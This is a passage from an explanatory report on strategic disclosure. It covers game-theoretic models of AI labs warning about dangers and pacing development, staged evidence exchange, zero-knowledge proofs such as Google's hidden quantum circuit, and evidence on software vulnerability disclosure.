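| 7 | 33.33% | 50.00% | 100% | +0.0767 |

The changes are small because even in the last row fewer than 8% of projects lead to a warning. A modest subsidy helps by prompting more warnings. Accident risk is lowest at a return of 2.475, and warnings do more harm than good when the return is above 4.95.

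In each of the first three rows, 60% of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. A regulator that looked only at the published warnings would see their number rise while their accuracy and the mix of laboratories stayed the same. It would miss that rivals were hurrying more often in response.

### A confidential channel

Suppose A can also report privately to some of the defenders, without B finding out. In Ding's example, a private report cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the same subsidy, a private report is worth 3.75 to A, compared with 4 for a public warning.

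An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting privately but avoids a possible loss of 3. It is therefore indifferent between private and public reporting if B reacts to 8.33% (0.25/3) of public warnings. If B reacted more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and B would have no reason to pursue the others. If B reacted less often, every advanced laboratory would report publicly, and B would want to pursue them every time.

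The private option thus cuts the share of public warnings followed by pursuit from 60.61% to 8.33%. Both kinds of laboratory also report more of the dangers they find, and about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately. The overall reduction in accident risk grows from 0.0244 points to 0.1593.

This depends on the channel being secure. If private reports leaked to B, advanced laboratories would lose their reason to use the channel. A private channel also gives less protection if the defenders who most need the warning can't take part.

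### Why unsubsidised warnings lower the risk

Ding proves that if A's only reason to give a warning is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings must reduce the risk on average. Let *L* be A's loss from an accident. A warning lowers the chance of an accident by *σ*, and B responds with probability *x* by hurrying, which raises it by *d*. Let *k* be the cost of reporting and *J* the business that A loses if B hurries. A gives the warning only if

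$$L(\sigma - d\,x) \ge k + J\,x$$

The right side can't be negative, so *σ* must be at least as large as *dx*. If a laboratory pays to give a warning despite the competition that may follow, it must expect the warning to prevent more accidents than it causes.

The result fails if the laboratory benefits from speaking in some other way. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 "fear-based marketing". If a warning attracts customers, a laboratory might issue it even though it increases the risk. A subsidy or legal protection for those who report could have the same effect.

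The laboratory must also judge the effects correctly and face the same accident risk as everyone else. If a warning protected the laboratory's own customers but made the rival hurry and endanger other people, the laboratory could have good reason to give the warning even though it made the world less safe.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how many warnings there will be. Without a subsidy, laboratories in the example report only about 4% of the dangers they find. In a second equilibrium, no laboratory gives a warning, because each expects B to treat any warning as a sign of progress and hurry in response. Ding argues that this silence is fragile, since less advanced laboratories lose less from pursuit and so have more reason to warn.

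### Openness that sustains a slower pace

One laboratory learns about another from Ding's warning. If each can see the other's progress, each also knows that the other will notice if it speeds up. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without the government making them.

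In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time after the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, but not before. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing at *g*.

Each firm sees the other's progress only when it deploys a new model, after a lag of *ℓ* years. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits. One unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. If disasters happen at a constant rate *λ* once capabilities are ahead of safety, speeding up is worth

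$$\int_0^{\ell} e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)t}\,dt \;+\; e^{\beta(1-g)\ell}\int_{\ell}^{\infty} e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)t}\,dt$$

The first term covers the period before the rival notices, and the second covers the race that follows. If both firms keep to the slower pace, each gets $1/(r-g(\alpha-\beta))$.

With *r* = 0.3, *α* = 1, *β* = 0.8, *g* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.3, the slower pace is worth 5 years of current profit and speeding up is worth 2.5 + *ℓ* years. Each year that a firm hides its progress adds a year's profit to the value of speeding up, so the firms can sustain the slower pace only if they see each other's progress within two and a half years.

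| Disaster rate *λ* | When the firms can sustain the slower pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Never |
| 0.2 | If the lag is at most 14 months |
| 0.3 | If the lag is at most 30 months |
| 0.5 or more | Whatever the lag |

Transparency matters only at intermediate levels of danger. If firms see little danger, they race even when they can watch each other, and if the danger is great enough, they hold back even when they can't.

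Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could report on progress before deployment, which would shorten the lag. This would make restraint possible but not guarantee it, because at any lag a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The model also assumes that the two firms start level and that there is no third firm that might refuse to cooperate.

Armstrong and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about openness partly because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. A laboratory therefore needs to know whether a rival will match its restraint before telling the rival how far it has got. If the rival won't, it learns only how hard it has to work to catch up.

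### Telling rivals what failed

Laboratories can also disclose failures. Joshua Krieger found in 2021 that drug companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival using similar technology dropped its own, even though the rival's exit reduced competition. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, cite this finding and ask whether making firms disclose failures improves decisions.

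In their model, several firms are considering the same project, and only the first to invest can profit from it. Each firm runs its own tests, which can show that the project is bad but can never prove it is good. Suppose there are two firms and the project has a 50% chance of being good. Investing costs 0.7 and returns 1 if the project is good, and each firm's tests detect a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year.

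If both firms publish every failure, they plan to invest after about six months without bad news. If they keep failures secret, neither invests before about 13 months, because each learns only from its own tests. They may wait even longer, since a rival that hasn't invested may have secretly discovered that the project is bad.

Either way, firms invest in 43% of bad projects. They use the extra information to invest sooner rather than to make fewer mistakes, because each fears that the other will invest first. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that a government mainly worried about bad projects might therefore prefer firms to keep their failures private, since this delays investment. A government would have that reason to prefer privacy for AI projects that could cause accidents.

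The results change if the firms disclose different amounts and the loser also gets something. A firm that reveals less than its rival learns faster than the rival does, so it can wait longer without fear of losing the race. The firms' combined profits are highest when one discloses everything and the other nothing. Requiring more disclosure from both can reduce those profits when the loser gets very little.

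A moderate subsidy for disclosure works best here, as in Ding's model, but for a different reason. At the best subsidy, each firm is equally likely to disclose everything or nothing, which maximizes the chance that their choices will differ. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that governments should first make losing less damaging and then encourage disclosure.

### What data could test these models

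To test Ding's model, researchers would need to know about the warnings that laboratories decided not to give. Ding proposes that laboratories record every dangerous finding in a confidential log held by a regulator or outside evaluator. Researchers could then check whether advanced laboratories withhold more of their findings.

A change from voluntary to compulsory reporting would provide another test. If A had to publish every danger it found, 70% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and B would hurry after every report instead of after 60.61% of them. However, compulsory reporting might lead laboratories to stop looking for dangers, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

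Researchers would also need to know what a rival had planned before it heard the news. OpenAI has said when it heard the Navier–Stokes rumour and when it started work, but researchers can't tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed its release schedule. Ding recommends comparing the dates of a rival's training runs and releases with its earlier plans. Researchers should also leave out purely defensive responses, such as giving more security teams access to an existing model.

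Researchers could test the other models more cheaply with Fernández Domingos and Han's game. They could hide the players' positions from half the pairs and vary how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, showing the positions should make people take more risks only when small leads matter a lot. Showing each player's moves several rounds late would test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that longer delays make restraint harder to sustain.

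## Sharing in steps, on conditions, or by proof

Ding's confidential channel protects a laboratory only if no rival can listen in. A discloser that can't tell friends from enemies can share its information in steps, release it only to a partner that has bound itself not to misuse it, or prove a claim without revealing the evidence.

### Two files and a possible impostor

Two security companies are investigating the same criminal gang. Each has a file, and the two files together would identify the gang's leaders, which is worth 5 to each company. But each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is a front for the gang. A front that received a genuine file would use it to cover the gang's tracks, which would leave the genuine company 10 worse off.

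Each file contains a sample of the gang's malware and a list of its bank accounts. Revealing the malware to a front is a loss of 2, and revealing the list is a loss of 8. A front has to forge its own file, and the forgery always has one flaw that an expert will spot. The flaw is in the malware 70% of the time and in the list 30%.

A company that sends its whole file first expects to lose 0.4 × 10 = 4 and gain 0.6 × 5 = 3, so neither company is willing to start. The companies could instead take turns, exchanging the malware first and then the lists.

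| What the first company knows about the second | Chance that the second is a front | What the first has already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | Nothing |
| Its malware looks genuine | 17% | Malware |
| Its list looks genuine too | 0% | Whole file |

The 17% comes from Bayes' rule. A front's malware passes inspection 30% of the time and a genuine company's always does, so the probability that a company whose malware passed is a front is 0.12/0.72. If the first company then sends its list, it risks losing another 8, but its expected loss is only 1.3 and its expected gain is 4.2.

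Over the whole exchange, the first company loses 2 to a front if the malware exposes it and 10 if it doesn't, or 4.4 on average. The chance of a front is 40%, so the expected loss is 1.76. This is less than the expected gain of 3, so the exchange goes ahead.

The example simplifies a model by two economists at Northwestern University. Dziuda and Gradwohl (2013), in *Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns*, asked when partners should exchange evidence gradually and when one of them should hand over everything first. Let $N_t$ be the share of its file that the company sending in round *t* has revealed so far, and let $h(N_t)$ be what it loses if that much has reached a front. Let $F(N)$ be the chance that a front gives itself away by the time it has revealed a share *N*. Add what each company expects to lose when the other is a front, and the total over *T* rounds is

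$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \bigl[F(N_{t+1}) - F(N_{t-1})\bigr]\,h(N_t)$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the partner's next reply exposes it, and $h(N_t)$ is what the sender has lost by then. In the example, the total is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, compared with 10 if one company sends everything first.

### What to send first

If the companies exchange their lists before their malware, the total becomes 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 15. Taking turns is then worse than having one company send everything at once, because both companies put their most valuable evidence at risk before learning much about each other.

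Dziuda and Gradwohl's test compares the share of impostors that the evidence so far would expose with the share of the total possible loss that it risks. The malware exposes 70% of impostors and risks 20% of the loss, so it is a good place to pause and wait for a reply. The list exposes 30% and risks 80%. If the share of impostors exposed is never larger than the share of loss risked, a single complete disclosure is best. If the two shares are always equal, the number of steps makes no difference. Partners who can choose the order should therefore begin with evidence that is hard to fake and risks little loss.

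Smaller steps help further, up to a limit, if each additional unit of loss exposes fewer impostors than the one before. If the share of the loss at risk equals the square of the share of impostors exposed, even an unlimited number of steps leaves two-thirds of the original expected loss. With the ninth power instead of the square, a fifth remains. When the number of rounds is fixed, the best plan can make later steps larger or smaller, even as the partners come to trust each other, depending on how quickly later evidence becomes less effective at exposing impostors.

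An impostor may also have something to lose by taking part. Dziuda and Gradwohl mention criminals who trade plans and contacts, any of whom could be an undercover police officer. If taking part means giving up information the police want to protect, an officer may leave before learning much. When impostors have something to lose, complete disclosure in one step is never the best plan for honest partners. Honest partners can ask for enough information at the start, and offer little enough in return, that impostors refuse to take part.

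The model's impostors lack a genuine file, but an enemy who had one would pass every test and then misuse what it received. Intelligence services have long exploited this by giving double agents true but minor secrets to pass on. Sharing in instalments protects a discloser from such an enemy only if the enemy has a reason to reveal itself early.

Joel Watson's 1999 and 2002 papers on starting small describe one such reason. According to Dziuda and Gradwohl's summary, good partners in his models want to stay together forever, while bad ones want to leave unless the partnership is growing quickly. For example, suppose a bad partner can take whatever is at stake and values next month's gains 20% less than this month's. If the stake is 10 now and will rise to 11 next month, the partner takes the 10, because the 11 is worth only 8.8 today. If it will rise to 30, the partner waits. Slow growth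 therefore makes bad partners leave while they can do little harm.

In Watson's models, both partners raise their stakes together, but in Dziuda and Gradwohl's model one partner can reveal much more than the other, which is why moving gradually isn't always best there.

### Releasing a secret only to a partner that is bound

Sometimes an agent can't share the useful part of a secret without also revealing the part that could be used against it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors assess its army, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point.

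Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100. The second country wins a war 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A strong country accepts nothing below 60, while a weak one accepts 20. The first country thinks the chance of a strong army is 40%. It offers 20, because this gets it 80 from a weak country and 20 from a war with a strong one, an average of 56, compared with the 40 it would keep by offering 60.

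If the second country is strong, it would like to prove its strength, but an inspection would also reveal its weak point. The first country could then gain 5 from a sneak attack there, and the second would lose 15. Without an inspection, the first country would have to guess between two places, and the loss from a wrong guess would be too large to justify the risk.

| Arrangement when the second country is strong | First country gets | Second country gets |
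|---|---|---|
| No inspection, so they fight | 20 | 60 |
| Inspection with no conditions | 45 | 45 |
| Inspection only if the first country is bound to offer 70 and not to attack | 30 | 70 |

The strong country refuses an unconditional inspection and goes to war, but both sides prefer the last arrangement to fighting. An ordinary promise wouldn't be enough, because the first country would gain by breaking it after the inspection. If the inspectors could measure the army without finding the weak point, no conditions would be necessary. A strong country would invite them, so a country that stayed silent would reveal that it was weak, as the software companies with low grades did.

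DiGiovanni and Clifton suppose that each player acts through a **commitment device**, which reads the other players' devices before acting. A device might reveal its player's secret and carry out the players' deal if the other player's device is the same, and otherwise reveal nothing and punish the other player.

They prove a **folk theorem**, a result about which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. With these devices, players can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each of them at least a certain minimum. The minimum is what a player could still get if all the others shared their secrets with each other but not with that player, and punished it as hard as they could. No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The sustainable payoffs include those of every outcome that meets the minimum and wastes nothing, such as the peaceful deal above.

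Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can make binding commitments but can't verify one another's secrets. Her version excludes any deal that would tempt a player to lie about its type. That rules out the peaceful deal, because a weak country would claim to be strong to get 70 unless its strength could be inspected.

The theorem assumes a great deal:

- Players can verify whatever the others reveal.
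- They can read one another's devices and be sure that these really control what the others do.
- Nobody can change a device after learning a secret.
- Everyone starts with the same prior and trusts the same source of random numbers.
- The players have already settled on one deal among the many possible ones.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2022 came close to this. They see the result as an ideal for designers to aim at, and show how computer programs that read each other's code might approach it. Two programs that each waited for the other to reveal first would wait for ever, so each reveals unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. A cheat can exploit this, but if $\bar u$ is the largest payoff in the game, it gains at most

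$$\bar u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

When *ε* is 1%, that is about 2% of $\bar u$.

Another problem with sharing a program's code is that it may contain the secret the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the programs in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other. The copies report only what they have agreed to reveal, and the environment deletes everything if either tries to send out more.

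A player also has to prove that the code it showed is the code it runs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a partial solution, a cryptographic system in which a company commits to one AI model and then proves that each response came from it. Such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would not show that the model has acceptable aims, or that the company is not running another model elsewhere.

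### Selling an idea without giving it away

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. This problem, known as **Arrow's paradox**, affects anyone who has to reveal a secret for others to take it seriously.

A seller can partly avoid the problem by selling information in instalments. Dziuda and Gradwohl cite a 2011 model by Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which a buyer doesn't know whether the seller is informed. The buyer and an informed seller do best by exchanging small pieces of information for small payments.

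If the discloser only needs to prove later that it had the information first, it can use a **hash commitment**. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, or find a second file that gives the same string. The discloser publishes the string now and the file when it is safe, and anyone can then check that the two match. Scientists once used anagrams for the same purpose. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin sentence in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

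A reader may be able to guess a short or predictable message from its hash. If a company published the hash of "RSA", a reader could hash the names of a few common algorithms and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the message before hashing it. The timing of hashes can also reveal information. A laboratory that published a hash after every discovery would reveal how many discoveries it had made. It could hide this by publishing a hash every day, whether or not it had found anything.

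The discloser needs a **zero-knowledge proof** to prove anything about what is in the file, because a hash can't do this. Cryptographers invented the method in the 1980s to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing why.

In a simple version, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him. His friend says that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that she can tell the balls apart, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is. He learned nothing else from her answers because he already knew whether he had swapped the balls.

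A security researcher who has found a software flaw can use such a proof to get around Arrow's paradox. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets someone prove they know of a flaw in a program without revealing the flaw or how to trigger it. The tool is meant to help researchers whose reports a software company might ignore, and who would endanger users by going public. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar method for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The proof reveals only the ledger's state before and after an attack, such as an emptied account, and the transactions in between stay hidden until the researcher has had a chance to claim a reward.

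### Recognising a warhead without seeing inside

Arms control inspectors face Arrow's paradox with much higher stakes. To count the warheads a country dismantles, they must know each object is a real warhead, but a measurement good enough to show this could also reveal its design.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge proof that a warhead is real. Inspectors shine neutrons through the object at a set of detectors that the host country has already loaded with counts. The host chooses these counts so that a real warhead would bring the total to about 1,000 at every spot. Where a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through, for example, the host preloads 700. A real warhead therefore gives the inspectors a blank picture. If the object is a fake that lets 450 through at that spot, the total there is 1,150.

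A dishonest host could preload detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a warhead they already trust, such as one picked from a deployed missile, and choose at random which set of detectors to use on which object. A host that prepared one set for the fake would escape detection only half the time, and its chance of escaping detection in ten such tests would be below one in a thousand.

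Princeton researchers tested the idea in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes. Using it in a treaty would be harder, because the inspectors would need a warhead they trusted for comparison, and the host would need to be sure that the inspectors never saw what it had preloaded.

### Google's hidden circuit

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with Shor's algorithm. How soon this might happen depends partly on how efficient a **circuit**, or sequence of quantum operations, people can design for the algorithm. At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that they had found much better circuits for the curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. One version of the full attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum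 computer, and 90 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. They estimated that a suitable machine could break a key in about nine minutes. No such machine exists, and the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

Most of the team worked at Google, which had previously published such circuits in full. This time it withheld them and published a zero-knowledge proof that they existed. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that an unsupported estimate could itself do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. The proof was meant to give people who had to replace their cryptography a reason to act quickly, without giving attackers the circuits.

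The proof covers one step of Shor's algorithm, adding two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the computation. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. Special software then produces a proof that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed. Google also published the circuit's hash, so that it couldn't later pass off a different circuit as the original.

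The circuit determines which inputs the program tests, so Google couldn't pick favorable inputs. Changing the circuit would also change the test. A circuit that was wrong on one input in a thousand would have about one chance in 8,000 of passing. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a few errors, so the circuit doesn't have to be perfect.

In April the security company Trail of Bits got Google's checker to accept a forged proof that a circuit did the calculation with no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that an invalid instruction could make the checker perform a gate without counting it. A second bug let the circuit erase information, which a quantum circuit of this kind can't do. Nobody could have distinguished the forged proof from a genuine one until Google fixed the checker. Google's scientific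 claims were unaffected.

Other software for producing such proofs has had similar problems. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 flaws, all of which the developers confirmed and fixed. A recipient who accepts a zero-knowledge proof has to trust several layers of complicated software instead of the discloser.

### What the proof gave away

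On June 1, two months after Google's paper, the French researcher Schrottenloher published nearly equivalent circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates, and the paper explains them in full. Bischoff writes that Google's algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement, dates the first match to Schrottenloher's paper.

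In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says the team never expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the proof appeared, the team had published a better way to do multiplication as part of a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points on a curve, and Schrottenloher noticed the link. The secret was weak because its main ingredient was already public, and no proof technique could have made it stronger.

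Readers still learned from the proof that a circuit of this size was possible, and Gidney thinks this knowledge alone can be enough to solve a problem. He also thinks that refusing to share a solution attracts people to it, especially in a field as small as quantum computing. Finally, he objects that a proof identifies who has the secret, so criminals and foreign governments know whom to threaten or rob.

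The numbers in the proof were informative too. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed two standard features of their method. Trail of Bits got a further clue from the qubit count. Earlier circuits based on one common method of division needed 512 extra qubits to keep track of their steps, so if Google had used that method, it must have found a way to avoid the overhead. An exact figure also gives competitors a target, because a team whose best circuit needs twice as many qubits knows to keep looking.

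An open contest soon beat that target. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, competed to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. Anyone could build on the best entry so far. By July 26 they had cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the contest circuit receives one of its two points in an easier form. But a version adapted for use in Shor's algorithm also needed fewer qubits and gates than Google's.

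It is hard to say how much of this the proof caused. Schrottenloher set out to match Google's result, and Gidney says that the paper led directly to a contest. But other researchers were already working on the problem and would have had Google's earlier papers anyway. A bare announcement with the same numbers would have given competitors the same target, though fewer people might have believed it. Gidney concluded that the benefits of the proof were negligible and wrote, "We should just publish openly." This judgement fits a secret that others could work out in two months, but a proof would be more useful for a secret that depended on something competitors didn't have.

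Google could also have proved a weaker claim, because its program shows only that a circuit stays below limits that the prover chooses. If Google had set the limit at 2,000 qubits, it would have given competitors a less demanding target, and the warning would have been less alarming. The weaker claim would have been enough if it still persuaded people to replace their cryptography.

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own cryptographic findings in December, they withheld their methods and offered no public proof. A zero-knowledge proof would also have hidden the methods, but it has to prove a definite statement, so the companies would have had to say which algorithm they could attack and roughly what resources the attack would need. Staying vague kept that information from attackers, but it also meant that outsiders had to take the word of the companies and the government, whereas anyone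 who doubts Google's claim can run the checker.

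## Software flaws, where defenders and attackers read the same notice

When Google proved that it had a better quantum circuit, both the people who needed to replace their cryptography and those who might want to break it could read the proof. Software companies have the same problem every time they publish a security notice. They publish thousands of notices a year, and researchers can count the attacks that follow, so software flaws are the best-measured case of disclosure to a mixed audience.

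### From discovery to installation

Most security flaws begin as programming mistakes and may go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds one can report it privately to the **vendor**, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The vendor then writes a **patch**, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and releases it to users.

| Step | What people learn | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
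| Discovery | Only the finder knows, unless attackers found the flaw too | Attackers who already have it |
| Private report | The vendor learns how the flaw works | The vendor, which can start on a patch |
| Patch | Anyone can compare the old code with the new | Users who update at once, and attackers skilled enough to work out what changed |
| Detailed notice | Everyone learns how the flaw works | Defenders deciding what to fix first, and less skilled attackers |
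| Installation | Nothing new | Users, one computer at a time |

A vendor can't avoid the dilemma by fixing a flaw quietly. According to Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, skilled attackers study patches and soon work out the details of the flaw. Most defenders lack the resources to do the same analysis, so a silent patch mainly hides the flaw from them.

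Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets the disclosure schedule in advance. A vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch. If the patch comes out on day 47, for example, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, although it may wait up to 14 more days for a patch that is nearly ready.

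### Whether to publish

Supporters of **full disclosure** want whoever finds a flaw to tell everyone at once, so that users can protect themselves and the vendor faces public pressure to act quickly. Under **coordinated disclosure**, the finder tells the vendor first and, in the traditional version, lets the vendor decide when to go public.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers reported flaws to vendors without setting a deadline for fixing them. Many patches took over six months and some never came, so the company's Project Zero team adopted a deadline. By July 2025, the team had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time. This figure may overstate the policy's benefit because, as Project Zero acknowledges, some vendors handle its reports before those without deadlines.

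The deadline is a form of commitment. A vendor that expected the team to give way would have less reason to hurry, and Google had granted extensions in only 10 cases. The best known involved Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that stayed private for 216 days.

The finder can also tell nobody, which is called **non-disclosure**. Spies and criminals do this so they can exploit the flaw, but there is also an argument that it serves the public. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla found that the data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. If so, fixing one flaw does little to reduce the supply available to attackers, while publishing it helps them attack anyone who hasn't updated. More encouragingly, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that researchers were discovering fewer and fewer old flaws in the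 operating system OpenBSD.

Whether to publish a flaw depends heavily on whether attackers would find it themselves. Suppose they would do $10 million of damage with a flaw that nobody else knew about, and $1 million to users who are slow to update if the finder published it with a patch. Publishing is then better only if the chance that attackers would find the flaw alone is above 10%. Project Zero says that it can't measure this chance for its own reports, but that attackers find the same flaws often enough to matter.

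### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asked when the programmers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" is right and when the military saying "loose lips sink ships" is. He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
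| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A street map belongs in the public domain box because everybody already has one. The position of a minefield belongs in the military box because the army can tell its own soldiers where the mines are and order them to keep clear, so it gains nothing by telling the world. Publishing the design of an encryption method helps defenders more than attackers if outside experts find its weaknesses and the designers fix them.

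Secrecy works best against an attacker who gets only one try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in, but his friends will walk around it. The defender can dig new pits between attacks, or use a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without learning where it is.

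Attackers can buy a copy of a popular program and test it at home as often as they like. Suppose a secret defence stops 90% of attempts, and anyone who gets past it tells the others how. The defence will probably stop a single attacker, but if 100 people try independently, the chance that it stops them all is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps most when a system has many users, when the discloser can't inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order users to install a defence. Most software meets all three conditions. The security specialist Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's claim that computer and physical security don't necessarily differ. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" he asked, pointing out that the theft of a chair is easier to notice. Defenders who can't see attacks can't learn from them the way Swire's army learns to dig better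 pits.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the model but noted that it rates its factors only as high or low. This matters most in the information sharing box, where disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. A detailed notice about an unpatched flaw usually belongs there, so the model alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish it.

### What the early studies measured

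Three studies put numbers on different parts of the trade-off, all with data from before 2012.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how vendors respond to public disclosure, using records from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to flaws, and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws. A vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment once the flaw was public. If a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing its patch each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

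Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, measured how attackers react to disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article in the LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to course notes from Temple University. Attacks began sooner and reached more firms when the finder disclosed the flaw to everyone than when the finder went to the vendor or a security company first. But they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

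Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the earlier end of attacks that full disclosure also made defenders act faster, because attackers drop a method once it stops working. They don't conclude that either policy is better. Equal numbers of attacks can do unequal damage, since every user is exposed when an attack comes before the patch. The flaws were also not randomly assigned to the two policies, so finders may have chosen full disclosure for flaws that were unusual in other ways.

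The study also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting many flaws. Attackers may be taking advantage of overworked defenders. If so, the harm from one notice depends on how many others appear in the same week.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied flaws that attackers exploited before the public knew about them. They had records of the files on 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They took flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited each one, and checked when those files had first appeared.

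The study identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously linked to such attacks. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted two and a half years. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That increase probably overstates the effect of disclosure, because the researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, which don't measure quite the same thing. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Still, repackaged copies of old files are unlikely to explain such a large rise, and the pattern makes sense because a few attackers use a flaw against chosen targets before disclosure, while many more use it afterwards against anyone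 who hasn't updated. The same notice may help an embassy that a foreign intelligence service has been spying on and expose thousands of small businesses to criminals.

### How much time defenders have

Attackers now respond to notices much faster. Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 and later exploited, 42% were first attacked within 30 days. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, reported that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported that about 32% of the flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2025 had been attacked by the day they were officially published, up from about 24% in 2024.

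These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck's figure also includes flaws that attackers were already using before the notice, and delaying those notices would only have prolonged the secret attacks.

Suppose that half of the users still exposed install a patch every ten days. If attackers need 63 days to exploit the flaw, only about 1% of users are still exposed when the attacks begin, compared with 71% if attackers need five days and 93% if they need one. To bring that 93% back down to 71%, users would have to update five times as fast.

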